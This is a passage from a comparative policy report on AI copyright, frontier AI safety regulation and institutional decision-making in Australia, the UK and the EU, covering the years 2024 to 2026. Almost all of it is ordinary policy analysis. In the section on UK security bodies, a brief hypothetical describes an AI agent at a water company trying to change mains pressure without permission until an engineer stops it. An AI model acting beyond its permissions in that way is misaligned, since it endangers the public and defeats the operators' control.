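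AI companies argue that they cannot practically negotiate with every creator. Rod Sims, a former chair of the competition regulator, rejected this in November, saying that supermarkets deal with far more suppliers than AI companies would need to, Australasian Lawyer reported. Sims had led the work on a code that made Google and Meta pay Australian media companies A$1 billion. His comparison works for publishers and record labels but is weaker for the open web, where millions of sites have no named owner, and the quota scheme is aimed largely at unprotected material online.

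Sims, a former head of an economic body, preferred negotiations or court rulings to either scheme. He warned that Australia could become a "tax haven" for AI companies, which he thought were seeking concessions they couldn't get in the United States. His support for creators fits with competition regulators' concern about powerful buyers, since a few AI companies are buying from thousands of creators.

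Sims also thought that foreign owners might challenge the schemes under Australia's constitution, which requires federal laws that acquire property to do so "on just terms". The News/Media Alliance argued in its letter that the proposals would also breach international copyright treaties and the free trade agreement with the United States. No court has considered either argument in this dispute. A successful constitutional challenge could end a scheme years after developers had trained on the works, even if every later government wanted to keep it.

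Opposition grew during the spring. APRA AMCOS launched a campaign called "Not theirs to take" with authors', publishers' and record industry groups, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026) reported that some artists in Albanese's Sydney electorate also objected to the opt-out.

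### The parliamentary committee's letter and report

Parliament's joint committee on AI was hearing evidence at the same time. Its members come from the government, the opposition and the crossbench, and it was chaired by a Labor MP, Jo Briskey, with a Liberal senator, Jonathon Duniam, as her deputy. On 13 October it sent Albanese an open letter with early advice, urging him to change copyright settings so that creators were paid and kept control of their work.

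Pocock then objected that the Prime Minister's office had checked the letter first. News agency AAP saw a marked copy on which a senior adviser had suggested several changes and written "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently. The marked copy is good evidence that the office saw the advice before the public did, but it doesn't show that the committee changed anything. Pocock said the chair didn't have time to consider changes.

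Even so, the incident made the letter less useful as a check on the government. The Office of AI and the adviser both worked for Albanese, and the committee was the most prominent body outside the executive looking at the same question. In another row on 21 October, Duniam clashed with Toby Walsh, an AI professor who had written that the committee should have asked OpenAI's Jason Kwon harder questions (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*).

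The committee tabled its final report on 24 November with more than 40 recommendations. These included an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had already announced, and a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. In recommendation 31, the committee asked the government to make it "easier and fairer" for companies training AI models in Australia to pay creators, with strong penalties for companies that didn't comply. It also wanted developers to be open about their training data, which the guardrails would have required two years earlier.

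The report does not specify how payment would work. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, observed that a payment scheme assumes developers can train on creators' work if they pay, whereas a lawsuit over past training would claim that they needed consent. On 20 November the law firm Shine Lawyers had begun investigating a class action against developers including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's report as support for creators' control. The committee can only make recommendations, and the government can ignore them.

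### What the government has decided

Of the steps below, only the privacy amendment is a statute.

| Date | Who acted | Action | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Industry department | Proposed the guardrails | Dropped; never law |
| Late 2024 | Parliament | Passed a disclosure duty for automated decisions | Law; takes effect 10 December 2026 |
| 26 October 2025 | Attorney-General | Ruled out a mining exception | Never formally withdrawn; copyright law unchanged |
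| 2 December 2025 | Government | Relied on existing laws for AI safety | Still policy for most high-risk AI |
| 15 July 2026 | Prime Minister | Created the Office of AI and promised artists control | Office operating; promise needs a law |
| 15 September 2026 | Senator Pocock | Tabled two confidential schemes | Leaked proposals |
| 10 November 2026 | Prime Minister | Announced frontier duties and a regulator | Needs a law |
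| 24 November 2026 | Parliamentary committee | Recommended payment with penalties | Advice only |

The government has two pieces of legislation to write. The AI standards, which cover data centres and copyright, are due early in 2027. Bansal expected draft legislation then, and if the government first publishes a draft for comment, the bill will reach parliament later than Albanese planned. The government had set no date for the frontier safety law when it announced the law's duties, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

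By the definitions used here, Australia has not reversed its copyright decision. The law is the same as it was in October 2025, and a developer that copies novels in Sydney without a licence still takes the same legal risk. But the refusal was meant to give creators certainty, and they lost that in September 2026, when the papers became public.

### What moving copyright to the centre changed

The Attorney-General's group was asking how AI companies could obtain licences under copyright law. The Office's brief is to unlock training, which assumes that training should happen. Both proposals in the tabled papers made the same assumption. Neither kept the present rule that a developer must have the owner's permission, although Sims, APRA AMCOS and the opposition all argued for keeping it. A rights ministry in charge of the drafting would probably have included that option.

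Some of the papers' content was not new, since Rowland's group was already examining how different licensing arrangements could support AI development, and collective licensing is an obvious candidate. The opt-out, under which silence counts as agreement, departs most clearly from her position. Because the papers were confidential, it's not known whether her department opposed the opt-out, proposed it or helped to write it.

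The move also joined the negotiations over copyright and data centres. While the Attorney-General was responsible for copyright, a technology company that wanted a concession had little to offer her, because her ministry does not approve data centres. The Office deals with training rules, energy and water together, so a company can make an offer on one in return for a concession on another. This could produce a better bargain for the country, or a worse one for creators, who have no infrastructure to offer in return.

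The News/Media Alliance and the Digital Creators Coalition both addressed their letters to Albanese. The Alliance copied its letter to his principal private secretary and two senior advisers but not to Rowland. This is weak evidence, since there are only two letters and foreign trade groups often write to heads of government, but it suggests that the creators' lobbyists quickly came to see the decision as his.

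It is harder to say whether the Office caused the change of direction. On the day Albanese created it, he gave it the job of unlocking AI training, so he had probably already chosen that goal and set up the Office to pursue it. The sequence fits the prediction that a centre-of-government office can override a ministry. It doesn't yet support the prediction that such an office settles disputes quickly, because there was still no bill nearly five months later.

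The centre also did not remove the main obstacle outside the cabinet, which is the Senate. Labor has no majority there and needs either the opposition or most of the remaining senators to pass a law. Cash opposed the schemes, and so did the Greens' arts spokeswoman, Sarah Hanson-Young, who accused the government of secretly consulting on how to appease big technology companies. Unless the opposition or the Greens change their position, a bill based on the tabled papers would probably fail. The frontier safety law looks easier to pass because the cross-party committee backed a regulator.

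### Investment offers, lobbying and elections

Investment is the most obvious alternative explanation for the change on copyright. Ministers expected AI to attract A$150 billion of data centre spending over ten years, and O'Leary had tied local training to copyright reform. But Australia was already attracting data centres without a copyright concession. In 2025 OpenAI had agreed to become a major customer of an Australian data centre, and by September 2026 Anthropic had signed a deal to lease part of a proposed A$32 billion site in Queensland. Anthropic expected to run its models there, but to train them there only if the law changed. Investment can explain why the government also wanted models trained in Australia, particularly since Albanese worried about the country becoming a "data warehouse" for products made elsewhere. It doesn't explain why the government refused a concession in 2025,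 when technology leaders were already making the same argument.

Lobbying better explains the content of the proposals. AI companies pitched a fund for creators in early July, and by October the News/Media Alliance was objecting to a funding pool. The similarity suggests the companies had some influence, though officials could have thought of a fund themselves, since governments have used similar arrangements for other kinds of copying. Creators lobbied too, and they got the refusal in 2025 and the promise of control in 2026. The evidence is consistent with the government giving each side part of what it asked for, by publicly reassuring creators while privately proposing terms closer to what developers wanted.

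Electoral pressure doesn't explain the copyright proposals well. Labor had no need to win over voters in September 2026, with the next election due by 2028, and it had little to gain from a scheme that the opposition, the Greens and artists in the Prime Minister's seat attacked. Electoral pressure would have favoured leaving the refusal in place, though it may explain why the consultation was confidential and why Albanese wanted a bill early in 2027, well before the campaign.

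An electoral explanation fits the safety decisions better. Labor proposed the guardrails before the 2025 election and dropped them after it, and it announced the frontier duties while public distrust of AI was growing. Albanese said that "social licence", meaning public acceptance, was critical. But the change of industry minister in 2025 and the breach in 2026 explain the timing at least as well, and one government's record is too short to distinguish between these explanations.

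## The United Kingdom's copyright and frontier AI decisions, 2024 to 2026

Australia's Attorney-General could reject a copyright exception in a press release because she was responsible for copyright. In Britain, the technology and culture secretaries shared that responsibility, and two years after ministers consulted the public, the government had neither changed the law nor promised to keep it as it was. The technology department was solely responsible for a promised law on frontier AI, but Britain has not passed that law either.

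### An opt-out with few supporters

Labour's plan was the second attempt at a broad copyright exception. After a consultation in 2021, the previous Conservative government decided to let companies copy protected works for any commercial purpose, with no way for owners to opt out, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). That government never legislated. Labour opened its own consultation on 17 December 2024, and preferred an exception with an opt-out and more openness about training data. Bryant (2024), then the minister for creative industries, told Parliament that owners struggled to control or charge for the use of their work, while developers struggled to navigate the law.

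Only about 3% of the 11,520 replies backed the government's preferred option, the opt-out. The UK Government pointed out in its March 2026 report that most replies sided with copyright owners and many reused template letters, so the figure is a poor guide to public opinion. But developers didn't broadly support the option either. A compromise wins support only if people prefer it to what they already have. Creators would have lost a good deal under the opt-out because the law already required their permission, and developers would have gained little because they could already train in countries with looser rules.

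### What Parliament obliged ministers to do

While the consultation was open, the Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament. Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* describes how the House of Lords kept adding copyright clauses and the Commons kept removing them, until the two houses compromised on a reporting duty. Wiggin's *AI and copyright* explains that sections 135 and 136 of the Act required the technology secretary to publish an economic impact assessment of the options and a report on how developers use copyright works. The duty did not require ministers to choose an option, and the assessment put no money value on any of them.

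Parliament placed this duty on the technology secretary alone. The consultation paper, the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024), had also gone to Parliament in that minister's name. When the Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* in March 2026, only the technology department had to reply.

The culture and technology departments shared the lead by agreement among cabinet ministers, so a prime minister could end the arrangement without asking Parliament. Both departments were named on the UK government's progress statement of December 2025. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Rt Hon Lisa Nandy MP* (2026) summarises a letter that the two secretaries of state wrote jointly to the Commons culture committee in March 2026.

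### Two ministers give evidence together

Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, answered questions together from the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 13 January 2026 (transcript in *AI and copyright*, 2026). Nandy said the government had made "a mistake" by starting with the opt-out as its preferred model. Kendall said that announcing a preference had been "probably the wrong approach" and spoke of a "genuine reset moment". She had been in the job for only three or four months, and her predecessor, Peter Kyle, had launched the consultation. Like the Australian industry minister who let the guardrails drop, she could give up a policy that someone else had announced.

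Kendall and Nandy hardly disagreed in the hearing, although under the theory of rival advocates one would expect Kendall to argue for developers and Nandy for creators. Nandy used the language of an economic body, calling both AI and the creative industries essential to the government's "growth mission", and Kendall dwelt on creators' wish for control and reward. Cabinet ministers have to defend one position in public, so a hearing is poor evidence of their private differences. One difference did show, over transparency rules backed by legislation. Nandy said the working groups of creators and technology companies had universally understood the need for them, while Kendall warned that many AI companies, especially the larger ones, thought such rules too onerous.

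Oliver Ilott, the technology department's own director general for AI, made the best argument against the opt-out. He explained that an opt-out that is hard to use burdens small creators, while one that is very easy to use would lead everyone to withdraw their work, leaving developers nothing to train on under the exception. He also pointed out that if a blogger quotes a paragraph from a novel in a review, nothing in the blog's code marks the paragraph as the novelist's, so software reading the page can't tell that her opt-out applies to it. Ilott saw a similar problem in combining a compulsory royalty with an opt-out, since a developer would have to negotiate with everyone who opted out, which is ordinary licensing again. That difficulty applies to both schemes in Australia's leaked papers.

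Ilott's candour counts against the idea that an economic body will hide evidence that helps the other side. But it came after the option had lost most of its support, so it did his department little harm.

The ministers gave two reasons for taking their time. Kendall wanted a complete package, because "it is not about picking out one bit without another". Nandy wanted to avoid repeating the parliamentary fight over the data bill and hoped to "find a solution that we know can hold". Both reasons are sensible, but a package delays its least controversial parts until ministers have settled the most controversial one. In January, Nandy confirmed that the government had committed to legislating on transparency, but the report two months later proposed working with industry on best practice, which would inform "any future potential legislation".

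### No preferred option, and no one clearly in charge

Kendall's statement of 18 March, published as UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), confirmed that the government no longer had a preferred option. The government would consult in the summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a real person's voice or face, and a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content would publish an interim report in the autumn. Ministers also promised a review of how creators can control their work online and a working group on whether government should help small creative businesses sell licences, but gave no date for either.

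In May the government told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that it had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the committee, was pleased that the opt-out was no longer the preferred option but wanted the government to create the conditions for a licensing market, according to the committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

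In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department, and Kendall left the government. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked a culture minister to clarify which minister and department now led on AI and copyright. In the same letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked when the consultation on digital replicas, which had been due in the summer, would begin.

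One part of the programme, the Creative Content Exchange, was already running. This pilot marketplace, with money from the state's research funder, tests whether collections held by bodies such as the National Archives and the British Library have commercial value for AI training. Nandy expected it to help establish a price for such material, since nobody had agreed one. If it works, more institutions will earn money from licences and have a reason to oppose an exception, so the pause slightly favours the exception's opponents.

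### Whether joint leadership caused the gap

The two departments made one decision together, to drop the opt-out, and it has outlasted Kendall and the prime minister she served. Otherwise they left Britain's existing copyright law in place, and that law has lasted because of earlier parliaments. The veto theory predicts this outcome when two departments share the lead.

Two comparisons weaken that explanation. The Conservatives also proposed an exception and abandoned it, so the opposition of the creative industries may explain more than Labour's division of the work. And the policy did not advance when the joint lead lapsed in July 2026. If Kendall and Nandy had been blocking each other, the removal of one should have freed the other to act. Instead, the issue lost the minister most visibly responsible for it. The joint lead may well have stopped the government from legislating for an opt-out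 that Ilott's own account shows to be unworkable, but the consultation results and the Lords would probably have stopped it anyway.

### The missing bill on the most powerful models

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation, the government made a vaguer commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill, as Joe Jones (2026) reported in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, although it did cover cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition.

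The government never published a text on frontier AI, so under this report's definitions it abandoned a proposal rather than reversing a decision. The technology department led on frontier AI without the culture ministry, and it got no further than the two did when they jointly led on copyright. So divided authority between two ministries can't be the general reason Britain does not legislate on AI.

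Under Burnham, the government's position shifted from one occasion to the next. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote to a Commons committee chair on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* reports that at the Labour conference soon afterwards he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese (2026)). His reasons were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

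The second reason would make safety policy depend on an unresolved copyright question. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and owners generally have to sue. A developer that bought enough licences could lawfully train a model of any power. British courts have not settled the copyright question. In the closest case, Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model after accepting there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. If the government later introduced a copyright exception to attract developers, it would also remove the obstacle Narayan was relying on.

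### The reorganisation of July 2026

The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, describes the transfer of the technology department's work to three others. The Department for Business and Trade gained science and innovation, and the culture department took on telecoms, online safety and the government's own digital service. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. The fact sheet does not mention copyright. DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), a September chart of the culture department, shows a unit for creative industries and AI, which suggests that officials there still work on copyright. The chart also lists the privacy regulator among the public bodies linked to the department.

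| Responsibility | Before July 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | Technology department | Cabinet Office |
| AI Security Institute | Technology department | Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation | Technology department | Business department |
| Online safety and telecoms | Technology department | Culture department |
| Copyright and AI | Technology and culture departments jointly | Unclear in October |

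In the same reshuffle, Narayan became the country's first cabinet-level AI minister. World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* immediately pointed out that IP had been left out. By September he was writing from the Cabinet Office, though the business department also put its name to his 12 October speech. A new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister. Its brief is to drive the overall AI strategy and unlock AI's opportunities for growth, prosperity and public services, which is much closer to the brief of an economic body than a rights body.

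The move has been slow, and in September ministers admitted that parts of the old department still had not been assigned to a new one (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). Khan (2026) recalled in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Burnham had needed persuading that AI deserved a cabinet minister. Another prime minister could reverse the arrangement as easily as he made it.

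### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute has lasted longer than any other institution in British frontier AI policy, although it has no statutory basis. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour kept it after the 2024 election, renamed it in 2025, and moved it to the Cabinet Office when the technology department closed. It now has more than 100 technical specialists. It has therefore met all three conditions for a durable decision. No law on frontier AI has yet been tested against those conditions.

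The AI Security Institute may have survived because it demanded little of anyone. Developers let it test their models voluntarily, so they had no reason to campaign against it, and each prime minister could use its expertise. But relying on voluntary access also makes it weak. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 12 October, described weeks of talks with the laboratories and the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. A regulator with a legal right of access would not have needed to negotiate for it.

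The move to the Cabinet Office also changed who might pressure the Institute. By Michael Ting's reasoning, a ministry keen on AI investment should not also run safety testing, and Burnham separated the two. But the Institute now shares a department with the people responsible for increasing the civil service's use of AI, who have their own reasons to hope that a model passes.

### What the security bodies did in October

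On frontier AI, security bodies did most of the practical work, and neither an economic nor a rights body led it. The measures Narayan announced on 12 October show how far that work reached:

- Scientists at the Institute were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.
- The Government Cyber Unit had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 stores of government code across 18 departments, and would extend the programme.
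- The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, was planning with the Institute and the culture department how to respond when an AI agent causes serious harm.
- Ministers were considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, so that organisations identify and report near misses involving AI.

The first two were under way, the third was planned and the fourth was a possibility. Only the bill could create legal duties, and those would probably fall on the operators of essential services, who Narayan said "would need to deliver them". Suppose an AI agent at a water company tries to change the pressure in the mains without permission and an engineer stops it. Under a stronger bill, the water company might have to report the incident. Under the measures Narayan outlined, the agent's developer could still release the next version without anyone's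 approval.

In his speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) explained the preference for institutions over statutes. He argued that Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills achieved little until it created inspectors in 1833. But the comparison also supports statutes. The inspectors were effective because they had a law to enforce, and the AI Security Institute has none.

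Rights bodies were largely absent from this work. In September a parliamentary committee concluded that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, although it had taken important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that people harmed by AI may have no way to get redress. Its examples included software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, a kind of harm that security agencies have little reason to look for.

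### Why the business secretary opposed a law

On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that he wanted a G20 agreement in 2027 to keep AI under human control, and that the AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) called on nations to come together urgently. Burnham's four principles included independent verification, but Khan noted that he did not commit to a new law.

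Six days later, on the BBC, Jonathan Reynolds rejected an AI law. He had returned as business secretary in July, with science added to his brief (Jones (2026), in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*). According to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, he argued that the leading models come from a race between the United States and China, which no single country could regulate alone. If Britain imposed duties on the developers, they might withhold their models, leaving it with rules but no one to regulate. For the same reason, he did not want independent testing before release to become a legal duty. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called that week for such testing to become the norm. The two positions are compatible only if developers keep agreeing to testing.

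Officials also had a narrower worry, that the Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. This differs from the access Reynolds discussed, because a company could keep selling a model in Britain while refusing to let the Institute see it before release, and would lose very little by refusing. The Institute's dependence on companies' goodwill then becomes an argument against giving it any powers.

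Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. His argument depends on whether developers would give up British customers to avoid a test. The leading developers did not leave the EU over its disclosure rules, which is some evidence that they would stay. But testing before release is more intrusive than disclosure, and Britain's market is smaller than the EU's, so a threat to leave may be more credible against Britain. Australia, whose market is smaller still, had announced compulsory evaluations on 10 November. If the large developers stay there once its law is in force, Reynolds's main objection will be much harder to sustain.

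## The European Union's AI Act and the authorities that enforce it

The European Union (EU)'s AI Act, which applies directly in all 27 member states, imposes binding duties on frontier AI of the kind that Britain's business secretary argued would make developers withhold their models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties with fines. The EU postponed another part of the Act, which regulates high-risk AI, a few days before it was due to take effect.

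### How the Act was made

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its digital department, DG CONNECT, led the work and is also responsible for supporting Europe's AI industry. One of the department's directorates covers both artificial intelligence and digital industry (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, 2024). An economic body therefore drafted a law meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights as well as improve the EU's single market and encourage people to use AI. The European Parliament gave the bill to its internal market and civil liberties committees jointly, and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, had to agree to the result.

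In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding duties on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. They proposed codes of conduct instead. France hoped that Mistral, a young French company, would compete with American developers, and Germany had the same hope for Aleph Alpha. Negotiators nevertheless agreed in December on binding duties, with heavier ones for the most powerful models.

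By late January 2024 Germany's coalition still hadn't accepted the deal, and other governments were waiting for its decision. According to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024), the Social Democrats and Greens supported the compromise, while the Free Democrats resisted, particularly in Volker Wissing's digital ministry. The Chancellor's office intervened, and a few days later Germany voted for the Act along with every other member state.

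The ministries split along party lines, and the Free Democrats might have objected from any ministry they held, so the episode is weak evidence that a ministry's mandate determines its view. The chancellor's settlement outlasted his coalition, which collapsed that November, because it had become a vote for an EU regulation, which no German government can repeal alone. Decisions made in a prime minister's office in Canberra or London have no such protection until a parliament passes them.

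### What the Omnibus changed

Different parts of the Act had different start dates. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify the Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (Pingen, 2026, *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*). The package's other main proposal concerned privacy and data law. The AI proposal became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

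| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
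| Duty to mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on sale |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay will have effects beyond the new start date, because the high-risk duties mostly don't apply to systems already on the market when they begin. A system loses this exemption only if its design changes significantly. Suppose that in October 2027 a company starts selling a program that ranks job applicants. Under the original timetable, the program would have had to meet the Act's requirements from the first sale. Now the company can keep selling the same exempt version to new customers indefinitely. Developers update AI products often, so many products will lose the exemption within a few years, but the rule gives developers a reason to avoid large changes. The exemption is more limited for systems intended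 for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also reduced some duties. Machinery now falls under its own safety law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. Concessions that the Act had reserved for small businesses now extend to somewhat larger companies. AI that only assists a user or makes a product work more efficiently does not count as performing a safety function, which will keep some systems out of the high-risk category.

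The duties on general-purpose models remained intact. Developers must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright, including owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. Some models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. As Novelli and colleagues explain, the developers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and protect them against cyberattack. The maximum fine for breaking any of these rules is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

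### Why the high-risk duties slipped

Parliament and the Council blamed the delay on late preparations. Standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies can use to show they have complied. For example, a rule that a hiring program must be accurate is hard to follow until somebody specifies how to measure accuracy and how much is enough. Governments were also late in setting up supervisors and the system for checking products before sale. Legislators concluded that starting on time would raise companies' costs too much.

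In Germany, for example, a government bill before the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, acknowledged that every member state had to name its supervisors by 2 August 2025. The law naming Germany's supervisors took effect on 29 July 2026, nearly a year late and two days after the postponement. Governments' lateness had become an official reason for giving companies more time. A government that disliked a rule could exploit this by preparing slowly, though a coalition collapse and an election could also explain Germany's delay.

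The duties on general-purpose models needed much less preparation because they apply to a small number of developers and only the Commission enforces them. They could start without 27 governments setting up authorities. A rule that depends on many bodies can fail if any one of them is late. Australia's guardrails, which would have covered high-risk AI throughout the economy, might have met the same problem if they had become law.

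Industry pressure is another possible explanation, since companies wanted relief and the Omnibus was an economic reform from the start. But if opposition from the largest economies had decided which duties were delayed, those for general-purpose models should have been first, because France, Germany and Italy had aimed their resistance at them in 2023. Those duties started on time. By 2026 developers had been under them for a year, and several of the largest had signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, so postponing enforcement would have favoured the companies that hadn't prepared. High-risk AI had no comparable group of prepared companies because its duties had not begun. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendment did not suspend any obligation that already applied.

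The nudification ban needed no standards either. It forbids companies to sell AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. An app built to make such material is illegal outright. A general image generator is illegal if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and its developer has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Users break the rule only if they use a system to make such material. The ban therefore imposes costs on ordinary developers as well as the makers of abusive apps, but few companies would want to campaign against it. The victims are also easy to identify, unlike people turned down by a biased credit-scoring program.

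The August deadline probably helped the Omnibus pass quickly. The AI Act should be hard to amend, because the Commission must propose any change and both Parliament and the Council must agree to it, yet the amendment became law in about eight months. If the two had failed to agree, companies would have faced the high-risk duties in August without the standards they needed to comply. Even legislators who supported the duties had reason to prefer a later date to a chaotic start.

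The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties when standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed, which gives companies a clearer target. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to decide whether to postpone the duties a second time. By the definitions used here, the high-risk duties are postponed rather than reversed, and the duties on general-purpose models have been kept so far, though the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026.

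### What the data protection bodies asked for

The Commission consulted two rights bodies on the Omnibus. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their joint opinion of January 2026 supported simpler rules but objected to several of the Commission's proposals (EDPB and EDPS press release, 2026).

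| Subject | What the two bodies advised | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk duties | Keep the original dates where possible and minimise delay | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| Systems in high-risk fields that their makers consider low-risk | Keep the duty to register them publicly | Duty kept, with a shorter form |
| Sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for finding bias | Allow its use only where bias could do serious enough harm | Allowed for all types of AI, under strict conditions |
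| Training staff to understand AI | Keep the duty on companies | Companies must support training but need not guarantee a result |
| The EU's own use of AI | State in the binding articles that the Supervisor's role is unaffected | Stated in the preamble |

The two bodies did best when they defended an existing duty, such as registration. A company decides for itself whether its hiring program is harmless enough to be exempt from the high-risk duties, and without registration nobody outside the company would know it had made that decision. The Commission had proposed removing the registration duty, but legislators restored most of it. The two bodies' opinion may not have persuaded them, since members of Parliament's civil liberties committee had their own reasons to object.

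The provision on sensitive data settles part of the conflict between privacy and equality. An employer may record applicants' race to check its hiring software for bias if other data, including artificial data, would not work. The employer must restrict access to the records, keep them from third parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. For most systems, the new provision allows these checks but does not require them, so a company can still avoid finding out whether its software is biased.

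The Commission said the whole digital package would save companies €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). That is about €11 for each of the EU's 450 million residents, and it includes changes to cookie banners and data rules that have nothing to do with high-risk AI. A delay alone saves little, because a company that must eventually test its software pays the same bill 16 months later. The lasting savings come from systems that escape the duties altogether, and the people judged by those systems lose the protection. Like the Productivity Commission's A$116 billion, the €5 billion is a total that doesn't show whether a particular rule is worth its cost.

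### The privacy changes had no deadline

The proposal to amend the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, has moved much more slowly. The Commission wanted data to count as personal only for organisations that could identify the person. Under this change, if a hospital replaced patients' names with codes, kept the key and sent the records to an AI developer, the developer could argue more easily that privacy law doesn't cover its copy. The two data protection bodies strongly urged legislators to reject the change, according to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes*.

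National governments agreed with them. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported that a Council draft of 20 February 2026 had dropped the new definition. France and Poland welcomed this in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). France had resisted duties on foundation models in 2023, so a government that wants light rules for AI companies may still defend privacy law. By May the Council's draft had removed three of the Commission's four main privacy reforms, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market.

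The fourth survived in some form. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data, sets standards for replacing names with codes, and would simplify the rules for training AI, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, saw it as releasing personal data for AI training at the expense of privacy. Civil society groups had called the idea a blanket permission, Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The Council's compromise would keep the definition the rights bodies wanted and give AI developers easier access to data.

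The changes aren't law yet, because Parliament has to agree, and its political groups were still far apart in October. Parliament made its industry and civil liberties committees jointly responsible, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The lack of a deadline explains the deadlock better than the joint lead does, because two committees also shared the AI proposal, which had a deadline, and it passed. If the privacy talks fail, the existing law continues, so those who prefer it can wait.

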